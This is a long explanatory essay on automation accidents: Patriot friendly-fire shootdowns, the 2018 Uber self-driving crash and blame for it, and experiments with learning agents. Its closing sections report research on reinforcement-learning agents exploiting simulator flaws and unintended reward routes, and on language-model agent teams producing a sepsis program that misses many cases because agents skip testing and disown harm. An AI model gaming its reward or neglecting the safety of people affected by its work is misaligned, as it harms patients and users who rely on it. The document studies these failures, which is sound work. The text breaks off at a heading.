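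Hawley had warned about the risks of automatic mode in a 1992 paper for the Patriot community, which had little effect. He considered the mode "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The contractor had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. According to Hawley, a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. The paper was unpublished at the time, and the version he cites appeared in 2005, so the evidence for how specific the prediction was comes mainly from him. He writes that human-factors specialists like him are very good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with an automated system but very weak at predicting when or how often.

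The 2006 test used software that the Army had developed partly in response to the shootdowns. Crews had not reached the expected standard before the test, and simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", by Hawley's account. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching operators how to question the computer's classification. Hawley reported that crews still made similar mistakes in tests, particularly in situations they had not practised.

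### Forty-one thousand flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The air-defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and the Patriots faced nine enemy missiles.

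That imbalance can make even a good classifier's warnings unreliable. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mislabels only one friendly flight in 10,000. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms along with nine true ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. In a war with the same number of flights but 400 enemy missiles, only about one warning in a hundred would be wrong. A crew trained for the second war would have good reason to trust the system's warnings, but much less reason to trust them in the first.

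Both sides of the argument about the Patriot's reliability could quote a figure to support their case. The batteries shot down a friendly aircraft in 18 percent of their engagements, but in only about one of every 20,500 coalition flights. With some 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of occasions when a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft. Measuring the rate of such a rare error would take a very large number of trials, although the pre-war tests had shown with far fewer that such errors could happen.

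The board recommended that the military repair Mode 4, set up safe return corridors for aircraft, improve the exchange of information between systems, and give Patriot operators more oversight and control of major actions. Hawley's group had made a similar recommendation about operators a month before the board reported in 2004. By 2017 Hawley was more doubtful, arguing that people are poor at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds, and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably. More control would have helped the crew that fired at ZG710 only if they had also had more time or a source of information besides the computer's label.

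The board also counted a third case of friendly fire, in which a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. This was probably the 24 March incident that the Los Angeles Times described in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, in which a Patriot battery had locked its radar on an American F-16 in preparation for firing.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

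Accident investigators have traditionally looked for a chain of events in which one failure causes the next, often ending with a person's mistake. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a different model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety is an emergent property that depends on how the parts of a system interact. A system can therefore be unsafe even if every part is reliable, and making the parts more reliable may not make it safer.

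In STAMP, a system stays safe because people, organisations and machines enforce limits on what it does. Each of these controllers needs a goal, a means of acting, feedback about what is happening, and a model of the process it controls. Accidents typically occur when that model no longer matches reality. The Tornado crew, for example, had the goal of identifying themselves and a switch for doing so, but got no feedback when the equipment failed, so they still believed their IFF was working.

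McCarthy (2013) applied the model to ZG710 in his master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, which Leveson supervised. He started with the physical encounter and worked up the chain of command, asking at each level why people there had allowed the conditions below them. The table gives his main findings for five of the levels.

| Level | What people there believed | What was missing |
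|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | An anti-radiation missile was attacking, and Mode 4 would identify any friendly aircraft | A second means of identification |
| Tornado crew | Their IFF was working | A cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | Possibly that IFF would make up for the missing data link | An instruction to narrow the classification criteria |
| RAF air wing | The test before take-off was sufficient, and pilots would learn of any later fault | An IFF check in flight |
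| Combined headquarters | Tests on the ground would ensure that IFF worked | Adequate rules for aircraft and missile batteries operating close together |

The thesis adds most in its analysis of the battalion. McCarthy argues that headquarters could have used the voice relay to tell the battery to narrow its criteria, and that the crew could have typed in the new values by hand. He also describes operating without a data link as a conscious decision, made so that the battery could protect nearby troops. But he worked mainly from the published summaries of the two official investigations, and several of the beliefs in the table are his inferences, as he acknowledges in the battalion's case.

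### The case against blame

McCarthy states a principle of Leveson's model: "Blame is the enemy of safety." The argument is that an operator's mistakes result from the conditions in which the operator works, so an inquiry that stops at the operator leaves those conditions in place for the next crew. The case of ZG710 supports this well, because replacing the crew would not have changed the broad criteria, the faulty warning circuit or the approach route. Fear of punishment may also keep witnesses quiet, and the RAF board relied on statements from American personnel.

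A family, a parliament or an allied government may reasonably want more than a list of conditions. Leveson's method provides much of the explanation that accountability requires, including who, if anyone, was responsible for enforcing each safety limit. But the method ends with recommendations, and McCarthy's analysis identifies headquarters and commands but does not cover what should follow for the people who ran them.

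The two demands conflict less than the slogan suggests, because a commander can be held responsible for letting a battery operate without its links even if no one accuses the crew of negligence. Hawley's account of the tests is evidence that safety can suffer when no one has this kind of duty. Equipment managers had to respond to bad results but training managers did not, and the training problems were the ones that persisted.

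The official findings on ZG710 cleared the crew and held nobody else to account. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament in May that "no single cause was to blame". The RAF board had found that the Patriot crew complied with their rules of engagement. McCarthy describes this as a finding of no fault, which goes slightly beyond the ministry's wording. On the same day as Caplin's statement, US Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, announced that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found no negligence and that no one had been charged or disciplined.

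The two governments emphasised different causes. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF on the British aircraft, while five of the RAF board's eight factors concerned the Patriot and the way the US Army operated it. Both accounts could be true, since the board was confident that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But if the crew followed the rules and the rules led them to shoot down an ally, the next question is who approved the rules, and neither government answered it in its announcement.

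Investigators were harder on the soldiers in the F/A-18 case. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to a Washington Post article by Thomas Ricks, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the published summary did not give details. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as foreseeable once it has happened. White's father, a former combat pilot, asked for no punishment and said he did not hold the young men responsible.

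### Shootdowns in 2024 and 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was preparing to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, had just attacked the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for another missile. The jet's two aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18.

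The Navy published its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes conditions that resemble those of 2003. The ship's IFF failed intermittently, the crew on watch did not know it was down, and the data link with other units kept dropping out. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. After reports of the engagement began to arrive, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

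A Navy officer told reporters at a briefing that the IFF trouble was an interoperability problem that also affected other ships, and that contractors were correcting the software. The Navy's statement of causes, quoted by Janes, lists too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. The investigators acknowledged the defective equipment but held the ship's commanding officer responsible, calling his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". They judged him against all the information available to the ship, which was considerably more than the crew near Ali Al Salem had in 2003. TWZ reports that the Navy removed the names of those responsible and any punishments from the published version, and a senior officer said, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

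Neither the American nor the Kuwaiti government appears to have published an investigation into the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued the same day, attributed the shootdown to Kuwaiti air defences during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. Soon afterwards, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) reported that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, a single jet had fired three missiles. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that Congressional Research Service data listed the three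 aircraft as lost to friendly fire.

Three days after the incident, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) presented it as a warning about AI systems. The article acknowledged that the cause was unknown but treated a Patriot battery as the most likely one. If the press reports are right, a pilot fired the missiles and the Patriot was not involved.

On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". That wording could describe a pilot's mistake, a fault in a targeting system, or both.

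## Tempe, 2018: a self-driving car whose layers cancelled each other's safeguards

Armed forces seldom publish what a weapon's software computed before a failure. Nobody recorded this at Dhahran, and the Defense Science Board's full report on the 2003 shootdowns is secret. A road accident in Tempe, Arizona, is much better documented. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber, the ride-hailing company, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car had stored every label its software gave her and every path it predicted for her, and investigators published the list. The crash also led to a criminal prosecution.

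The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that establishes the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, investigated the crash. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains the findings, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives more detail about the software.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving software, cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. At 9.58 pm the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the central reservation, on the car's left, at a place with no pedestrian crossing.

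The software first labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or course.

Two of the prediction rules mattered that night. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It also assigned no goal to any object labelled "other", and so treated that object as standing still.

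| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
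| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. It had been slowing slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

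Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg walked about seven metres in about four seconds from where she was first detected to the edge of the car's lane. Any two of her positions a second apart would have shown that she was moving sideways. The sensors had measured those positions, but each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no previous positions.

Keeping the history might not have been enough on its own. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use both the history and the goal, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. At 3.9 seconds before impact that history was only 0.3 seconds long, so the goal may have outweighed it. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. It detected the danger 0.3 seconds later, apparently because she was now fully in the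 car's lane and not because it had identified that she was crossing.

### One second of waiting

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or an increase in deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The driver could also take over, but she got no alert when the second began.

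If the danger remained after the wait, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. At Tempe the wait ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowing began before the collision.

The wait used up most of the time left before impact, but removing it alone would have changed little. Deceleration could increase only at the permitted rate, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and it had 1.2. By a rough calculation from the board's figures, the impact speed without the wait would have been about 35 miles an hour instead of 39. Uber later quadrupled the permitted rate, and by the same calculation, making that change and removing the wait would have reduced the speed to about 23.

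The car could brake harder than the software allowed. Police tests showed that it could have stopped on this road from its speed at that moment in about 21 metres, and Herzberg was about 22 metres away. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

At 3.9 seconds before the crash, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped with less than half the permitted deceleration. A correct prediction then would have made the emergency rules irrelevant.

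### Why each rule was there

The classification layer combined data from three kinds of sensor and gave more weight to recent observations. Changing a label is not a fault in itself, because a program that never revised its first classification would be worse.

Neither NTSB document gives Uber's reason for discarding an object's history when its label changed, but a plausible one is that if a "vehicle" turns out to be a bicycle, the earlier positions may belong to something else. A rule like Uber's guards against the error in the hypothetical air-defence example, where the weapon joined two aircraft into one track. At Tempe, the rule caused the opposite error by splitting one person into a series of objects. Treating unknown objects as stationary is also defensible, since a program that cannot identify an object has little basis for predicting where it is going.

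Uber introduced action suppression because it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Sudden braking endangers anyone following. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of those crashes.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritise one command over another if the two conflicted.

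Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the variations the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

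By December 2018 Uber had changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system had priority, so that both could run together. The conflict between the systems was real, but the companies solved it within nine months once the crash gave them a reason to.

The last safeguard was the person in the driver's seat. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

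Each of these decisions relied on a safeguard that another decision had weakened. Uber could justify delaying the brakes because a driver was ready to take over, but it had removed the colleague who might have kept her attentive. Switching off Volvo's braking was acceptable if Uber's software could do the same job, but Uber's software, unlike Volvo's, would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The board concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety without fully replacing it.

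### The missing rule

Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a marked crossing, and gave them no goal anywhere else. It could still use a person's measured speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it consistently labelled them a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

The NTSB is not quite consistent about why the labels were wrong. In one passage it blames the missing rule about pedestrians crossing away from crossings. In another it says the software could identify pedestrians there but would not expect them to cross, which fits the design better. The missing rule explains the failed prediction, but not why the label kept changing. For that, the board offers only the general difficulty of identifying objects. If Uber trained its classifier on examples, as developers usually do, the changing labels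 came from learned rules, but programmers wrote all the rules for how the car responded to them.

The board's preliminary report, quoted by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, found that "all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally". The behaviour was emergent in the engineering sense, since nobody wrote a rule to ignore a woman crossing the road. But as with the Patriot's clock, someone who had the rules and thought to ask about this case could have worked out the result on paper. Whenever the system changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's tracking history, and without a history or a suitable goal it could not predict a path across the road.

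Uber had good reason to ask. Its test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from marked crossings, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company trained its drivers for this situation on a closed course, using motorised dummies, but its software had no rule for it. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place".

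Uber later let the software assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a marked crossing, and keep an object's history when its label changed. When the company ran the sensor data through a version from September 2018, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers had studied for months. The test shows that they could correct the fault, but it gives little evidence of how the new version would handle a case nobody had thought of.

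### A settlement and one conviction

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days of her death, well before investigators had published any findings. The family's lawyer did not disclose the terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*).

The criminal case took five years. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the local prosecutors, in Maricopa County, passed it to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She returned the case so that Maricopa could consider charges against the driver, and recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

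Eight months later the NTSB reported that Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Cameras in the cars recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

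The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. The state did not require companies to apply for permission before testing such cars with a person inside.

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Street safety advocates criticised the decision to charge her but not her employer, according to Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). That year Uber announced the sale of its self-driving division to Aurora, a start-up, in a deal worth $4 billion, according to BusinessLive's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

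On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber shared the blame. He told the court that a crash was "not a question of if but when" once the company had put her in the car without a colleague.

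### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named the pattern that Vasquez's defenders saw in the case. She posted the first version of her paper in April 2016, almost two years before Herzberg died. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly attribute responsibility for an accident to a person who had little control over the automated system involved. Just as a car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a collision and absorb the force, the person nearest to a failure in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, an important difference is that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

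Much of the Tempe evidence supports her. Uber, not Vasquez, decided how the software would treat pedestrians, when it would brake and how many people would sit in the car. Like Hawley, the NTSB found that people are poor at watching an automated system for failures. It added that they get worse as the system gets more reliable. Researchers call this effect automation complacency, and it is closely related to the Patriot crews' automation bias. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's final safeguard therefore depended on a person doing a job that people predictably do badly.

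The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Since the previous autumn drivers had in fact also had to record events on the tablet, but it showed nothing that needed her attention in the 19 minutes before the crash. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

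Vasquez disputed part of this. Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told investigators that her own phone was in her bag and that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's records contradict that account. In all of these versions, she was not watching the road.

She also had the means to prevent the crash, since touching the brake or the steering wheel would have given her control at once. The streetlights were adequate, and nothing blocked her view. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly, but an attentive driver would have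 had longer than that. Vasquez could also see the road for herself, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information except the computer's label.

The human-factors website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its analysis, because the board described how badly people supervise automated cars and then named the supervisor's lapse as the probable cause. The objection has some merit, since the figure of two to four seconds describes an attentive driver, and the board's research suggests that few people stay attentive through hours of watching a car drive itself. But complacency explains a wandering mind better than it explains starting a television programme before the trip, which Uber's rules forbade.

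Elish's idea therefore fits the handling of Uber better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. Vasquez had some control, and she failed to perform a clear duty. Her guilt does not settle whether the company should also have faced charges, because two parties can both be negligent. Uber had already caught 18 drivers using phones, which was a warning that others would do the same. Polk cleared the corporation in a letter that gave no reasons and did not mention the managers who had removed the second employee. Although Vasquez was prosecuted, no one at Uber had to explain in court why the company had relied so heavily on her.

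## Experiments with learning agents: behaviour that nobody wrote

People had written the rules that mattered most at Tempe and Dhahran. Investigators could find Uber's one-second wait in the program and ask who had put it there. When a program learns its rules in training, there may be no such line of code to find. The AI company OpenAI gave an early demonstration of this in 2019 with a game of hide-and-seek.

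### Six strategies and one reward

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) built a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. Each player was an agent, a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. It could move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so the other team could not move it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers had to stand still for the first 96.

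After that, each hider gained 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. Agents lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area. No agent got points for touching a box or a ramp. The agents learned through reinforcement learning, a training procedure that adjusts a network's numbers so that actions followed by higher scores become more likely.

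| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| early on | both | hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | hiders | build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | seekers | climb a ramp into the shelter |
| 110 million | hiders | drag the ramps to the edge and lock them there |
| 380 million | seekers | ride on top of a box to the shelter |
| 458 million | hiders | lock every box before building |

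The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues. The figures are rough milestones, since the same paper by Baker and colleagues elsewhere gives 132 million games for locking the ramps.

The researchers had expected no new strategies once the ramps were locked. Then the seekers began pushing a box up to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding it across the arena, which the team called box surfing. It worked because of two rules the designers had written. An agent could move itself whether or not it was standing on the ground, and a box it had grabbed moved with it.

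Anyone who had asked what happens when an agent grabs the box it is standing on could have worked out the answer in a minute, much as with the Patriot's mismatched clock conversions. It was much harder to predict whether training would ever produce this behaviour. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out was to run hundreds of millions of games, so the appearance of box surfing is a good candidate for weak emergence in Bedau's sense.

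Packt Hub lists other exploits the team observed. Hiders used flaws in the simulated physics to push ramps out of the arena, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI wrote in its post about the experiment that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

In a variant of the game, seekers scored by collecting food and hiders lost the same number of points. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner before play began and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues called this "completely surprising", although it was a very effective strategy under the reward they had written.

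People chose the physics, the possible actions, the reward, the network design and the learning procedure. These choices had a large effect on what the agents did with the objects, although nobody chose that behaviour directly. When the team removed the walls and had one hider play one seeker, only two of the six stages appeared, but with enough variety in the arenas the sequence was "fairly robust". Although nobody had predicted the results of the first run, somebody who had seen them could therefore predict a good deal about a second run.

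### A fixed function that is hard to read

When training stops, the network's numbers stop changing. The standard hide-and-seek network had 1.6 million of them. The network uses an agent's observations and its memory of the game so far to calculate a probability for each possible action. The program then draws an action at random using those probabilities. Only the draw involves chance, because the calculation is a fixed function that always gives the same probabilities for the same observations and memory.

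A tiny network shows why such a formula is hard to read. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. It calculates *p* = *a* + *b* and *q* = *a* + *b* − 1, replacing any negative result with 0, and then outputs *p* − 2*q*.

| *a* | *b* | *p* | *q* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. A programmer would have written "if exactly one sensor is on, sound the alarm", and a reviewer could have asked whether that was wise. In the network, this behaviour comes from how the numbers work together rather than from any single number, and the easiest way to discover it is to try all four input combinations.

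No one can test a hide-and-seek agent on every possible input. Its inputs included 30 distance sensors, and even if each could give only ten readings, there would be 10³⁰ combinations. Baker and colleagues therefore watched the agents play and kept statistics, such as how far the boxes moved. Box surfing appeared in the statistics only as a slight increase in box movement. They expected that judging agents by watching them would become unmanageable as simulated worlds grew.

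The former US defence secretary Ash Carter wrote in 2022 that AI systems make so many tiny calculations that literal transparency is "completely impractical". A developer can record every calculation, but the record contains no rule short enough for a person to check.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes older autonomous systems as relatively predictable because they followed a known set of rules. That may be true on average, but the Patriot and Uber's car also followed rules that their makers could read, and both still had accidents. Readable rules proved most useful afterwards, when investigators could identify which rule had failed.

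### One question, eighty answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

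A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the model gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

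Thinking Machines found that the variation here came from how servers batch requests, not from the popular explanation, the rounding effect described earlier in which parallel processors finish their additions in a varying order. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same batch always gives the same result, but its size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word.

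When the researchers made the software add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also slowed the software. In a separate test, a set of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's answers.

Whether such a system is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as its input. The server is deterministic if the input is everything that all its users send, but not from the perspective of one user who sees only their own question. An investigator who has saved the question, the answer and the model may be unable to reproduce the answer without a record of how busy the server was.

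A drone that runs a network on its own processor, one image at a time, avoids this problem, but a drone that takes orders from a language model on a shared server may not. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested language models directing ten simulated drones. Each task was repeated ten times from identical starting conditions, so any differences between runs came from the model alone.

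### Teams that did worse than one agent

Developers increasingly have several language-model agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves safely alone also does so in a team. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

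The researchers had made the two goals incompatible, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases meant spending at least $1,445 a patient on average. Sometimes one agent did the whole job. In the basic team, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that all ran the same model and could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times.

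With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the two weakest. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a model alone, or of a team on a different task, were poor predictors of how a team would behave.

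Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for people doing less in an emergency because others could act. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed harmful results less often. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to treat it as outside their assigned part. Averaged across the models, single agents did 24 points better than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

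This is a statistical association, and the researchers relied on another language model to label the agents' behaviour. The link was also weaker for the news recommender. But the pattern resembles that of the invented air-defence weapon, in which no layer was responsible for the safety of the whole system.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

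Those agents shared a goal, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person and had to share a scarce resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. In each scenario, they compared a team of these agents with a single coordinating agent that served everybody.

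The teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. With the computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. Without a way to exchange messages, they achieved 7 percent. Larger teams also had a larger share of idle members. In teams of four running Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of the agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did.

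Timing caused much of the trouble in the group orders. One user would make a special request, such as only a side dish, and another agent might place the final order. The request had nearly always been sent by then, but the agent placing the order had seen it only 47 to 67 percent of the time. This resembles the timing clash between software layers described earlier. When the researchers blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they repeated the runs without this change.

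The remedy differed by setting. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. Teams therefore do not necessarily do worse, but Paliskara and colleagues found the right fix only after studying how each kind of team had failed.

### Drone swarms and the argument from numbers

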